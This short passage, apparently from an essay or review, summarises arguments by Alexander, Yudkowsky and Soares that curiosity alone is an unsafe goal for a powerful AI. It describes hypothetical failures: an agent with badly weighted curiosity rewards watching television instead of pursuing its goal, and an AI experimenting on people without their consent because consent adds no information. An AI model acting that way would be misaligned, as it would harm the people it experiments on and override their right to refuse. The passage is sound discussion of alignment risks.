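Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but he objects to making it the whole plan. In people, curiosity comes with other values that limit what they will do to satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even the fondness people feel for a curious raccoon depends on parts of the human mind separate from the urge to investigate. An AI could have that urge without feeling any kinship with other creatures that share it.

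Engineers already combine curiosity with other rewards, and if they weight these badly, an agent can end up watching television instead of pursuing its goal. To be safe, a powerful AI that valued curiosity would also have to value people's welfare and their right to refuse. An experiment can yield the same amount of information whether or not its subjects agreed to take part, so a reward for information gives an AI no reason to ask for their consent.
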